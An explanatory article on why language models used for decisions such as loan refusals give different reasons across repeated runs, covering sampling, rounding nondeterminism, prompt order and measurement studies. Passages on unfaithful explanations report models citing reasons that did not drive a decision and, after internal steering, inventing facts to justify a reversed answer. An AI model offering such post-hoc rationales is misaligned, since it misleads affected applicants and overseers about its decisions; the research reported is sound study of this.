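# When a language model gives different reasons for the same decision: explanation stability and the right to an explanation

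## What does it mean for an explanation to be stable?

Explanation stability is the degree to which a large language model gives the same reasons when someone puts the same case to it again. A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a loan file and a question, it can write a decision and, if asked, reasons for it. Banks, employers and public bodies have begun to use these models to help decide who gets credit, a job interview or a benefit. Someone an organisation turns down may have a legal right to an explanation that they can understand and, if it looks wrong, contest.

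### How a model writes a decision and its reasons

A language model writes one token at a time. A token can be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or white space, as Raschka explains in *Next-Token Prediction*. The model takes all the text so far and calculates a probability for each token that could come next. *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, from Georgetown University's CSET, gives the example "Mary had a little", after which "lamb" is the likely continuation. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text, many times over for a long answer. As Raschka notes in *Autoregressive Text Generation*, the software cannot select a token until the previous one exists.

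A setting called temperature controls how random each choice of token is. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token. At higher settings, it picks at random, with more probable tokens more likely to be picked. Suppose that after the words "The main reason is the applicant's", the model gives "debt" a probability of 45 per cent and "short" 35 per cent. Some answers will then open with the applicant's debts and others with a short credit history, and the rest of each answer will continue from the word picked. Outputs can also vary for other reasons, even at temperature zero. A run is one pass of a model over one input, producing one output.

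An organisation that wants both a decision and reasons from a model has to choose which the prompt asks for first. If the reasons come first, their text becomes part of the input from which the model calculates the decision. If the decision comes first, the reasons cannot have influenced it, because the model had not yet written them. In either order, they are decision-time reasons if they come from the same run as the decision and the organisation stores them with it. Later reasons come from a new run, for instance when the applicant writes in to ask why. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, point to evidence that asking a model to explain its prediction can change how accurate the prediction is.

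### Twenty refusals and one letter

Suppose a bank uses a language model to assess loan applications and runs one application through it 20 times. All 20 runs end in a refusal, and the applicant receives one letter. The main reason given is the applicant's debt ratio (the share of income that goes on repaying debts) in 9 runs, a short credit history in 7 and irregular income in 4.

If the bank drafts that letter from one of the 20 runs picked at random, there is a 45 per cent chance that it will give the debt ratio as the leading reason. An applicant who is given that reason can't tell that most of the runs gave a different one. The stated reason matters because someone who reads "debt ratio" may pay off a credit card and apply again, while someone who reads "short credit history" can do little except wait.

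Decision stability is how often repeated runs on the same case reach the same decision, and in the loan case it is perfect. Reason stability is how often repeated runs give the same grounds, whatever the wording, and its value depends on how one counts. *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) groups the justifications from repeated runs by content and divides the size of the largest group by the number of runs. For the loan, that gives 9 out of 20, or 45 per cent. Another measure is the share of pairs of runs that agree. The 20 runs form 190 pairs, of which 63 share a leading reason (36 on the debt ratio, 21 on the credit history, 6 on income), or 33 per cent. Both figures are correct, so a percentage for reason stability means little without its formula.

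Calling an explanation stable also means little without a rule for what counts as the same reason. "Debts too high for income" and "excessive debt ratio" give the same reason in different words. Ku and Siddiqui (2026), in *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator*, compare the exact text of the reasons, so any rewording counts as a change. Shergadwala's software groups justifications by meaning, but its threshold is strict enough to separate "155 words" from "156 words". It may also separate two phrasings of the same judgement about tone, which would make the scores for reasons in ordinary prose somewhat too low.

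Real systems can also repeat a decision while giving different reasons for it, as in the loan case. Shergadwala had four models check whether computer-written personnel texts, such as performance reviews, followed the instructions for writing them. At temperature zero, the models repeated their verdicts more than 99 per cent of the time on average, but their justifications ranged from nearly fixed to mostly different from run to run. Those verdicts were about documents, not people. *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026) describes a task closer to a decision under rules, in which a model had to approve or remove 100 cases, each repeated 1,000 times at a temperature of 0.1. No decision flipped in the 100,000 runs, yet the reasoning was moderately or highly unstable in half of the cases. The researchers had deliberately chosen contested cases, half of them marked beforehand as likely to flip,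 so the 50 per cent figure can't be assumed to apply to ordinary caseloads.

The stability of reasons has to be measured across cases where the decision stays the same. If a decision changes from refusal to approval, the reasons should change too, so that change shouldn't count as instability. *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026), which studies text classifiers, handles this with a separate count of explanation changes that includes only cases where the predicted label stayed the same after the input was slightly altered.

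### Three ways of putting the case again

Giving a model "the same case again" can mean repeating the run, changing the prompt or using a new model version, and it is unreasonable to expect its explanations to be equally stable across all three.

In a repeated run, the same model version receives the same file and the same question. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations of AI systems, states the old and strict standard for this case as "Identical inputs should have identical explanations" and calls the property consistency. Researchers have agreed on this standard more readily than they have built tests for it. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, collected 362 works that propose measures of explanation quality and sorted the measures into 41 groups. Two of the 41 groups directly address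 consistency, and two of the 41 have a record of use on explanations written in natural language, which is the form a refused applicant gets.

Changing the prompt alters the question but not the file. Herrewijnen and colleagues list spacing, capital letters and punctuation among the things that can shift a model's output, and mention that removing one comma may be enough. The review literature has a looser standard for this, called continuity, under which similar inputs should get similar explanations. But it is unclear what counts as similar, because two prompts that a bank clerk would read as the same question are different strings of tokens, and the model's calculation starts from the tokens. Asking for reasons later nearly always changes the prompt too. The first prompt asked for an assessment of the application. When the applicant complains a month later, the clerk asks why the bank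 refused it, so the input now includes the refusal.

A new model version is the largest change. A version is one fixed release of a model, and the company that provides it may replace or withdraw it. Ku and Siddiqui warn that the version that made a decision may therefore be unavailable by the time somebody examines the decision. The reviewers disagree about whether its successor should give the same reasons. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* records a requirement that two models with the same outputs for all inputs should also have the same explanations. Dembinsky and colleagues deliberately omit that requirement, arguing that two models can reach the same prediction by different reasoning. Their view seems better for language models. Two versions hardly ever agree on every input, so the requirement would seldom apply. And if the new version reaches its refusals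 differently, its reasons may be true of its own refusal without explaining the one in the applicant's letter.

### Stable reasons and true reasons

Faithfulness is the extent to which an explanation reflects what actually led the model to its output. Researchers distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to a human reader. A fluent paragraph about debt ratios is almost always plausible, but the debt ratio may have had nothing to do with the refusal, even if the model mentions it in every run.

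A reason's stability does not establish whether it is true. If a model's refusals depend on the applicant's postcode but it gives "debt ratio" as the reason in all 20 runs, it has perfect reason stability and the reason is false every time. If the debt ratio and the short credit history both weighed in every refusal, both reasons are true even when the model gives one in some runs and the other in the rest.

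How worrying it is that a model's reasons vary depends on whether they can all be true. Shergadwala gives an example where they cannot. Models used to check whether a text kept to a word limit repeatedly passed it but reported different counts, 185 words in one run and 192 in another. A text has only one length, so the variation alone proves that at least one justification was wrong. In the loan example, the reasons can all be true, because an applicant can have high debts, a short credit history and irregular income at once. Dembinsky and colleagues remark that an event often has several valid reasons. The split of 9, 7 and 4 is therefore compatible with all three explanations being true, but equally with all three being false.

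Stability doesn't prove that the decision is right, either. *When Stability Fails* (2026) describes tests on scientific tasks with a known statistical answer, where models' outputs were often highly stable across repeated runs but agreed poorly with that answer. Even if a bank's model refuses the same applicant in 20 out of 20 runs, the refusal may still be wrong.

### Two meanings of "self-consistency"

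Researchers use "self-consistency" to mean two unrelated things, and a reader who confuses them will mistake evidence about decisions for evidence about reasons.

The older use comes from *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022). In this method, a model solves a problem many times, writing out its reasoning each time, and the most common final answer is chosen by majority vote. This raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on a set of school mathematics problems from 56.5 to 74.4 per cent. The vote counts only the answers, not the reasoning behind them. The method needs the reasoning to vary, because the idea is that an answer is more credible when several routes lead to it. In the loan example, majority voting returns "refuse" by 20 votes to none, but it doesn't help the bank choose what to write in the letter.

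This sense of the word is still current. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses it and explains why the vote can work even for a model that is usually wrong. If 12 of 40 runs reach the correct answer and the 28 wrong ones are scattered over many values, the correct answer still wins. This depends on the wrong answers being scattered, and Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found that they are less scattered when a model uses a reasoning mode. Althoubi compared the same models with reasoning on and off, and in all ten comparisons two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with it on. If 15 of the 28 wrong runs give the same answer, that answer wins the vote. Agreement between runs is still some evidence that an answer is correct, but weaker evidence than the original argument assumed.

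When applied to explanations, "self-consistency" has another meaning, which is that a model behaves on changed inputs as its explanation implies it would. A clearer name for this is explanation-behaviour agreement. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, illustrate it with a job application. They asked a model, Llama 2, whether a candidate was a good fit for a senior software post, and it answered no. They then asked for a minimal edit to the CV that would change the answer to yes, and the model replaced a biology degree with one in computer science. When they gave it the edited CV in a new session, it answered yes. They needed a new session because the model might otherwise have said yes only because they had just asked it for an edit that would produce that answer.

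Madsen and colleagues treat passing this kind of check as a sign that the explanation was faithful. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, think this goes too far because such checks compare only the model's outputs, not how it arrived at them. The parts of a model that produce its answers could differ from the parts that produce its explanations. They therefore consider agreement between outputs necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

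The bank could check its letter in the same way, by lowering the debts in the file, leaving everything else unchanged, and running the model again. Another refusal would be evidence against the debt ratio as the reason, though not conclusive, since the short credit history might be enough for a refusal on its own. An approval would show that the debt ratio affects the model's decision. By Parcalabescu and Frank's argument, however, it would not show whether the sentence in the letter describes how the model reached the original refusal.

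## Why does the same model give different reasons for the same case?

In the loan example, the bank gave the same model version the same file and question 20 times and got three different leading reasons. The most obvious cause is that the software picks each word partly at random. But outputs can differ even with that randomness switched off, and the wording of the bank's prompt also affects which reasons appear.

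### How one word redirects an explanation

Before a model has probabilities for the next token, it has scores. It calculates one score for every token in its vocabulary, and a score can be any number, positive or negative. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, set out how the software turns these scores into probabilities. It divides each score by the temperature, raises e (about 2.718) to the power of the result, and divides that by the total for all tokens. If zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of token i is:

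pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose again that the text so far is "The main reason is the applicant's", and that only three tokens have a realistic chance of coming next. The model gives "debt" a score of 2.00, "short" 1.75 and "irregular" 1.19. The formula then yields these probabilities:

| Temperature | "debt" | "short" | "irregular" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 92% | 8% | under 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 34% | 11% |
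| 1 | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| 2 | 39% | 35% | 26% |

The scores are the same in every row. Even at 0.1, about one explanation in 13 would open with the short credit history.

Once the model has picked "short", "credit" becomes very likely, then "history", and a sentence about how recently the applicant opened a first account may follow. The explanation may never mention the applicant's debts. Hydari and Iqbal give a customer service example in which a difference of a few tokens determines whether a system looks up an order or passes the complaint to a human.

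The randomness comes from a pseudo-random number generator, a program whose output looks random but depends entirely on its starting value. Hydari and Iqbal point out that two copies of a model with the same input, settings and starting value will write the same text if they also calculate exactly the same scores.

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same text

At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips it and takes the token with the highest score. The same file should then always produce the same letter. In practice it often doesn't, because computers round their numbers, and rounding means that adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different sum.

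A computer that keeps only three significant digits can get different totals for 1,230, 4 and 4, depending on the order in which it adds them. If it starts with 1,230 + 4, it gets 1,234, which rounds to 1,230. Adding the other 4 gives 1,230 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1,230 + 8 is 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a program that added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders. The true total was zero, but the program produced 102 different totals.

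Thinking Machines say the order of addition changes from one run to the next because it depends on how many requests the server is handling. For language models, they reject the common explanation that chips do many calculations at once and add up the results in whatever order they finish. They ran one large multiplication, of the kind these models use, 1,000 times on the same chip, and the results were identical to the last digit.

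A server usually processes several customers' requests together, as a batch. If the batch is large, each of the chip's processing cores can compute whole sums. If the batch is small, this would leave some cores idle, so the software splits a single sum between several cores and combines the partial totals. This is faster, but it changes the order of the additions. A calculation is batch-invariant if the result for one request stays the same whatever other requests share the server. Most servers' calculations aren't batch-invariant because their software uses whichever method is fastest for the current batch size. The bank can't control how busy its provider's server is, and usually can't see it, but this may affect which reason appears in the letter.

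Thinking Machines measured the effect by giving Alibaba's Qwen3-235B model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the place of Feynman's birth. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". With batch-invariant software, which runs more slowly, all 1,000 responses were identical.

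The size of the rounding errors matters too. Models commonly run in a 16-bit number format called BF16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models at temperature zero on 12 setups that differed in the type of chip, the number of chips and the batch size. With BF16, one small reasoning model's output differed between setups on more than 90 per cent of the problems in a mathematics test. With a 32-bit format, which keeps about seven digits, the figure fell to 2.2 per cent, but this format doubles memory use and running time. The BF16 figure would probably be lower for a bank that always uses the same hardware and asks for a short letter, since the comparison included changes of chip and the model wrote long answers.

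Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of additions to the timing of parallel calculations. Thinking Machines dispute that explanation, but Yuan and colleagues' measurements don't depend on it. In their example of a split, "know" led "have" by 49.75 to 43.91 per cent in one setup, and "have" led by 46.65 to 46.64 per cent in another. Rounding could change which word led only because the two were so close.

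In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in the probabilities themselves, which they recorded over 50 runs in each setup. Rounding noise noticeably changed probabilities between about 10 and 90 per cent but hardly changed those near 0 or 100. The noise in the scores was similar at all probability levels, so the difference comes from the formula that converts scores into probabilities. When only two tokens are likely, a small change in the gap between their scores changes a probability p by roughly p(1 − p) times that change. A change of 0.04 in the gap therefore moves a probability of 50 per cent by one percentage point, but a probability of 99 per cent by only 0.04 of a point.

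### Why reasons vary more easily than decisions

The model cannot both refuse and approve a loan, and serious weaknesses in the file may make refusal overwhelmingly likely. But the three grounds in the loan example are compatible, so the model can begin with any of them without contradicting what it has already written.

Suppose that at temperature 1 the model gives "refuse" a probability of 99 per cent. The chance that 20 runs all end in refusal is then 82 per cent. If the three possible leading reasons have the probabilities in the table (45, 35 and 20 per cent), the chance that two runs give the same one is 36.5 per cent. Rounding noise is also more likely to change the reason than the decision, because by Fu and colleagues' results it would barely affect the 99 per cent but could affect the other three figures.

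Explanations also vary more than decisions because they are longer. A decision takes one word and an explanation perhaps a hundred tokens, and Fu and colleagues note that longer outputs have more opportunities to diverge. If each of 100 tokens had a 1 per cent chance of departing from the usual text, 63 per cent of explanations would differ from it somewhere. Many of those differences would change only the wording, as in the "New York City" example.

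This account fits the results of Shergadwala and of *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, where verdicts hardly changed but justifications did. Neither study tested it, though, and the way reasons are compared could instead explain the results. Verdicts are easy to compare, but software that is too strict about what counts as the same reason, as Shergadwala's may be, makes reasons look less stable than they are.

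A fairly simple experiment could help decide between the two explanations. Researchers could compare files that contain one ground for refusal, such as heavy debts on an otherwise spotless record, with files that contain three. If the leading reason varies as much in the one-ground files, having many grounds to choose from isn't the cause. They could also give the model more possible decisions than reasons, by asking it to choose between ten loan amounts and justify the choice with one of two fixed reason codes. The decision should then be less stable than the reason. A third test could use the model's word probabilities, since Fu and colleagues suggest that those from a single run may be enough to estimate how much rounding noise will affect the text. If the account is right, the probabilities at the word for the decision and at the first word of the reason should predict how often each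 one changes.

### Deciding first or reasoning first

If the prompt asks for the decision first, the model calculates "refuse" from the file and the question alone. Apart from rounding differences, this calculation is the same in all 20 runs, because the text before the decision is the same. The different reasons that follow can, at best, describe different parts of that one calculation. The model also writes them after the word "refuse", so it is producing text that fits a refusal.

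If a model writes its reasoning before its decision, each run may reach the decision from a different text. The reasons can then really affect the decision, but variation in them can also make the decision vary. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026), a study of models that choose movements from camera images, places reasoning written first on the causal path to the decision, so an error in the reasoning can change what the model decides.

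Reasoning that a model writes before its answer doesn't always affect that answer. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, interrupted models after each sentence of their reasoning and made them answer at once. With Qwen3-4B, a small model, the forced answer stayed the same from before the first sentence to the end in 59 per cent of multiple-choice questions. The figure was 98 per cent when the task was to pick a software tool from a list, but only 19 per cent on mathematics problems with a numerical answer, where the written steps usually changed the answer. A loan decision has a short list of possible answers, like the tool task, but may also involve arithmetic, and it's unclear from these results which task it resembles more.

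*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested whether five small models' final answers to yes-or-no questions could be predicted just before the models began to reason in writing. The researchers used a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal numbers. On most tasks it scored above 0.9, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored lower, between 0.69 and 0.88, on logical deduction, the task where written reasoning improved accuracy most. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, at most 20 per cent of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task.

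They then altered the internal numbers to push the models towards the opposite answer. Some models invented facts to support it, and one wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, tested a similar intervention on decisions about whether to use an external tool. It reversed between 7 and 79 per cent of decisions, depending on the model and the test, and the models often wrote reasoning that justified the new decision.

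Being able to read an answer with a probe doesn't prove that the model has settled on it. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested whether probes instead detect the word a model is about to write. On logic puzzles, just before Qwen3.5-4B mentioned a wrong candidate, a probe could identify that candidate 97 per cent of the time. A probe for the final answer was right 22 per cent of the time, close to the 19 per cent expected from guessing. With a different model, task and probe, the final answer was easier to read than the candidate about to be mentioned, so Han and colleagues don't claim that their first result holds generally. Their objection applies less to the work of Cox and colleagues, who took their readings before the reasoning began and could also change the answers by intervening.

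Cox and colleagues also found that written reasoning can override an early answer. When they replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning that contained a mistake, more than half of every model's answers changed on a task about spotting anachronisms, even though the models hardly needed reasoning for that task. Asking for reasons before the decision therefore lets them influence it, but a separate check is needed to tell whether they did in a particular case.

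Whether a model gives its verdict or its justification first may matter little for accuracy when the question is easy. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) compared the two orders on fact-checking. Llama 3.1 was right in 69.7 per cent of cases with the verdict first and 72.5 per cent with the justification first, while Qwen3-8B was right in 89.5 and 88.0 per cent. But individual verdicts can change even when overall accuracy is similar, and a refused applicant is concerned only with the verdict in their own case.

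Reasoning models complicate the choice because they write out their reasoning before the answer. If the answer is a decision followed by a letter, the reasoning could have influenced the decision but the letter could not. The letter may repeat grounds from the reasoning or leave some out.

### The prompt and the intended reader

A request for an explanation can change the decision as well as the reasons. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) had 20 models choose between pairs of gambles. Some prompts asked only for a choice, while others also asked for a one-sentence justification or a short mathematical one. Conversational models often chose differently depending on what kind of justification, if any, the prompt requested. Their choices also changed with the order of the options and with whether the prompt described gains or losses. Models trained for mathematical reasoning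 were much more consistent, though some were still affected.

Asking for a one-sentence justification brought most models closer to choosing the gamble with the higher expected payoff, but asking for a mathematical one often undid part of that improvement, so asking for more explanation did not reliably lead to better choices. Because Ge and colleagues did not separate prompts that put the choice first from those that put the explanation first, it is unclear from their results whether the written reasons changed the choices or the request alone did.

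They varied the style of explanation rather than its intended reader, but the mechanism should be similar. "Explain this to the applicant" and "explain this to the bank's auditor" are different inputs, so they lead to different probabilities for the tokens that follow. The applicant's version might start with the debts because the applicant can reduce them, while the auditor's might start with whichever ground the lending policy lists first. If the instruction comes before the decision, it could affect the decision too. The bank can rule that out by getting the decision before mentioning the reader. The two explanations may still give different grounds, and the decision can't have depended on either explanation because both were written after it.

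## How often do the reasons change while the decision stays the same?

In the loan example, all 20 letters refuse the loan, but only 33 per cent of pairs share a leading reason. In studies of real models, the results range from reasons that almost never change to reasons that change in most runs. Differences in the task explain much of this range, as do differences in how researchers compare reasons.

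### Ways to compare reasons

The share of runs in the largest group of equivalent reasons is easy to understand, but it depends on the number of runs. With two letters, the share is 100 per cent if they match and 50 per cent if they don't. If someone repeatedly picked two of the bank's 20 letters at random, the share would average 67 per cent, but it is 45 per cent for all 20. The share of matching pairs would average 33 per cent however many letters they picked.

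*Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) adapts the largest-group share to reworded prompts. The model answers several versions of one question at temperature zero, and the score is the share of answers that match the most common one.

Many letters give more than one reason, and the Jaccard index can compare their lists. It divides the number of items two lists share by the number of different items across both. If one letter names the debt ratio and a short credit history, and another names the debt ratio and irregular income, they share one reason out of three and score 0.33. *When Stability Fails* uses this index to compare lists of genes. The index ignores order, which can matter a great deal in a letter. If all 20 letters named all three grounds but led with different ones, every pair would score 1, even though only 33 per cent of pairs would share a leading reason.

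Word overlap applies the same calculation to the words in two texts, but it is a poor measure of whether they give the same reason. "The main reason for refusal is a high debt ratio" and "The main reason for refusal is a short credit history" give different reasons but share 7 of their 13 distinct words, or 54 per cent. "Debts too high for income" and "excessive debt ratio" give essentially the same reason and share no words.

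Two explanations can give the same reason in different words, so researchers often compare them using an embedding model, which turns each text into a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity then compares the lists, and a score of 1 means that, treated as vectors, they point in the same direction. But two letters about the same loan will probably score high even if they give different reasons, because they are about the same subject.

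To measure agreement between decisions, many researchers report kappa, which corrects for chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means only as much agreement as chance would produce. Kappa can be misleading when nearly all the decisions are the same. In one of Shergadwala's tests, models repeated their verdicts 99.8 per cent of the time, but kappa was only 0.52 because chance alone would produce almost as much agreement when verdicts are so one-sided.

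### Stable verdicts with unstable justifications

Shergadwala, who works at the human resources software company Workday, simulated two applications that such a company might sell. One turned notes about an employee into a performance review, and the other turned a worker's history and goals into a statement of career vision. Four models each wrote a text for each of 80 invented employees, producing 320 texts. The same four models then judged all the texts by answering yes-or-no questions about them and justifying each answer. Each model judged each text 90 times at temperature zero, for a total of 115,200 judgments.

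Average agreement on the verdicts was between 99.3 and 99.99 per cent, depending on the application and the type of question. Reason stability, measured as the share of runs in the largest group, varied far more:

| What the judge checked | Reason stability |
|---|---|
| The review has no more than 200 words | 19% |
| The career statement keeps to its word limit | 30% |
| The career statement is action-oriented | 35% |
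| The review encourages improvement | 40% |
| The review has a constructive tone | 71% |
| The headline is a punchy slogan | 83% |
| The review gives at least two project examples | 96% |
| The review contains a required phrase about growth | 99% |

Word counts came out lowest because the judges couldn't count words reliably, so their figures differed between runs. Differences in wording can't explain the 19 per cent, because the software that grouped the justifications compared only the numbers.

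When judging style, the judges had to choose their own evidence. To show that a statement was action-oriented, a judge might cite the word "transform" in one run and "lead" in another. Both words could be in the text, so both reasons could be true, as with the three grounds in the loan example. Reasons were most stable when the question was about a specific item in the text, because there was little else to cite.

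Some of the gap between style and quotation may come from the grouping method. The software compared only the quoted words for quotations but most of the sentence for style, so a reworded style reason could count as a new one. But it also compared most of the sentence when grouping reasons for whether the career statement had the right file format, and reason stability for that check was 95 per cent. The method therefore can't explain all of the low scores.

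The number of runs also affected the results. For the 200-word limit, reason stability fell from 33 per cent in groups of five runs to 19 per cent over all 90, as one would expect from this measure. For constructive tone, it rose from 62 to 71 per cent. A likely explanation for the rise is that the grouping program can put two different sentences in the same group if others lie between them in meaning, and more runs produce more of these in-between sentences.

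These judges checked documents rather than people, and they are old models by now, among them Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. Newer models may count words better, but it is less clear that they would settle on one piece of evidence when several would do. *Escaping the Agreement Trap* found the same pattern in moderation decisions too.

### Repeated runs in finance

Finance researchers have rerun models on a much larger scale, but they compared labels and texts, not reasons. In *Assessing Consistency and Reproducibility in the Outputs of Large Language Models*, Wang and Wang (2025) ran five kinds of task 50 times each at temperature zero on three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o). They collected more than 3.4 million outputs.

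Decisions with few options were the most stable. When GPT-4o-mini judged whether sentences from company reports were forward-looking, it gave the same label in all 50 runs for 96 per cent of them. When it sorted sentences from US central bank statements into five classes, the figure was 56 per cent. This fits the idea that outputs vary more when more answers are acceptable, although the five-class task may also have been harder. Similarly, when predicting company earnings, all three models almost always repeated the direction of the change, but the predicted amounts differed between runs by an average of 2 per cent for GPT-4o and 10 per cent for GPT-3.5-turbo.

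GPT-4o-mini's summaries of company documents had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 between runs, while their length differed by about 8.5 per cent. The 0.98 figure does not show that a model's reasons for a decision are stable. Shared subject matter can raise the score, and a model writing a summary follows a source text that already contains the main points, whereas a model writing a refusal letter has to select a few grounds from a file.

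Wang and Wang also compared the models with human experts who had labelled the tone of sentences from financial news. GPT-4o-mini's runs agreed with one another more than the experts did on 52.5 per cent of sentences, and less on 4.8 per cent. This result compares one model with itself and several people with each other, so it doesn't show that a model is steadier than an individual loan officer. A fairer test would have the same expert label the same sentence again.

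Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, used a much stricter standard, counting two outputs as a match only if their text was identical. They ran five models on three tasks at temperatures of 0 and 0.2, with 16 runs per condition and 480 in total. At temperature 0, two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and IBM's Granite-3-8B, produced identical text every time. The largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, had a consistency of 12.5 per cent on every task, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 3.5 to 36 per cent.

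Consistency also depended on the task. Four of the five models always repeated their database queries exactly, even at a temperature of 0.2. On questions from banks' annual reports, Mistral-Medium's consistency fell from 56 per cent at temperature zero to 25 per cent at 0.2.

Khatchadourian and Franco, who both work at IBM, conclude that large models are inherently unstable and that banks should use small ones for credit decisions. Their evidence is weak. They tested only one large model, GPT-OSS-120B, and Thinking Machines got 1,000 identical responses from a model almost twice that size by changing the software that ran it. The way the provider ran GPT-OSS-120B may therefore explain the result better than its size. Exact matching is also a poor way to measure whether the reasons changed.

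### Decisions that change on a rerun

Decisions can vary as well as reasons. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two other models' answers to 500 coding and mathematics prompts and either pick a winner or call a tie. The model version was fixed and the temperature was zero. When the test was repeated without changes, the overall score moved by about one point out of 100, but the outcome changed on 21.2 per cent of prompts. Similar numbers of changes went in each direction, so they nearly cancelled out. A bank that monitored only its overall refusal rate could likewise miss many changed decisions.

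Most of the changes were in close contests. When a separate run had produced a tie, 43 per cent of outcomes changed on a rerun, compared with about 5 per cent when that run had shown a strong preference. A borderline loan applicant would probably face a similar risk, while one with a very weak or very strong application would not.

Yorke's results also suggest that asking a model for its reasons before its decision may make the decision less stable. When prompts asked for reasoning first, the verdict changed on rerun 18 to 21 per cent of the time, compared with 2 to 7 per cent when they asked only for the verdict. We would expect this if differences in the written reasoning led to different verdicts. However, some of the verdict-only prompts also left out other instructions, and the judge called ties far more often without reasoning, so the reasoning may not account for the whole difference.

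Writing reasons first can still make different models agree more. In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026), six models applied written rules to Korean customer support conversations. Asking for a rationale before the verdict raised agreement (kappa) between different providers' models from 0.55 to 0.64 with the rules in Korean, and from 0.71 to 0.78 with the rules in English. Each model's agreement with itself over three repetitions was mostly higher, with kappa between 0.74 and 0.97. These results don't necessarily conflict with Yorke's, because Yorke's task depended on preference and this one on set rules.

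### What a different prompt does to the explanation

Studies that change a prompt need a baseline, because some outputs would have changed on a rerun anyway. In Yorke's experiment, adding a description of the task as coding assistance changed 23.3 per cent of outcomes. But rerunning each prompt unaltered also changed 21.2 per cent of outcomes with the original prompt and 17.7 per cent with the new one, an average of about 19.5 per cent. The description therefore accounts for only about four percentage points.

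The most detailed evidence on explanations comes from entity resolution, the task of deciding whether two records describe the same thing, such as two shops' listings for one camera. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and the small model Llama 3.1-8B on ten datasets at temperature zero. For each pair of records, the model answered yes or no and scored how much each field, such as the title or the price, had contributed to the answer. One of the three prompts asked for all this directly, another asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the third included ten worked examples.

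The researchers ranked the fields by score and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are the same, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. If there are no ties, a tau of t means that (1 + t)/2 of all pairs of fields are in the same order in both rankings. ChatGPT-5 averaged about 0.6, so a new prompt reversed roughly one pair in five. For Claude and Llama, tau was often between 0 and 0.5, so a new prompt often reversed between a quarter and a half of the pairs.

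Changed answers probably explain little of this for ChatGPT-5, because it was highly accurate on eight of the ten datasets and so must have given mostly the same answers. But tau gives a swap between two unimportant fields the same weight as a swap between the top two, so we can't tell from these figures how often the leading reason changed.

The reasons also changed with the level of detail requested. Teofili and colleagues also asked the models to score individual words, then averaged the word scores within each field. The resulting ranking of fields often had almost no correlation with the ranking from the field scores. A bank could run into the same problem if it asked a model which parts of an application mattered and then which individual entries did.

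One likely cause is that the prompts defined what a score meant but not how to calculate it. When the researchers asked the models how they had calculated their scores, Llama described different methods for different records, including word similarity, the difference between two values and alphabetical distance, while Claude gave much the same description each time.

Teofili and colleagues repeated every experiment five times and report that their results varied by less than 5 per cent between runs. But that figure is for summary measures, and Yorke's reruns show that a summary can stay steady while many individual results change. It therefore doesn't establish that a given pair of records would get the same explanation twice.

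### Explanations that differ with the applicant's name

In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda (2026) wrote 80 scenarios about hiring, credit, medical triage and legal judgments. Each scenario had two versions that differed only in a demographic attribute, such as the race or gender that a name suggests. Both versions stated the same decision, and the model only had to explain it. Five models, run at temperature zero, produced 400 pairs of explanations.

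The two explanations in a pair differed in length by an average of 30 words (median 13.5). The number of distinct points they made differed by an average of 3.7 (median 2). Software counted the points by grouping sentences with similar meanings. Qwen3 32B had the largest differences in length, averaging 74 words. It sometimes wrote fewer than ten words for one person and several paragraphs for the other.

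These averages don't show that the models treated demographic groups differently. Veldanda didn't rerun the prompts with the same name to see how much the explanations would vary anyway, and tested only whether the typical size of the difference was greater than zero. Random variation would pass that test too, because a size can't be negative.

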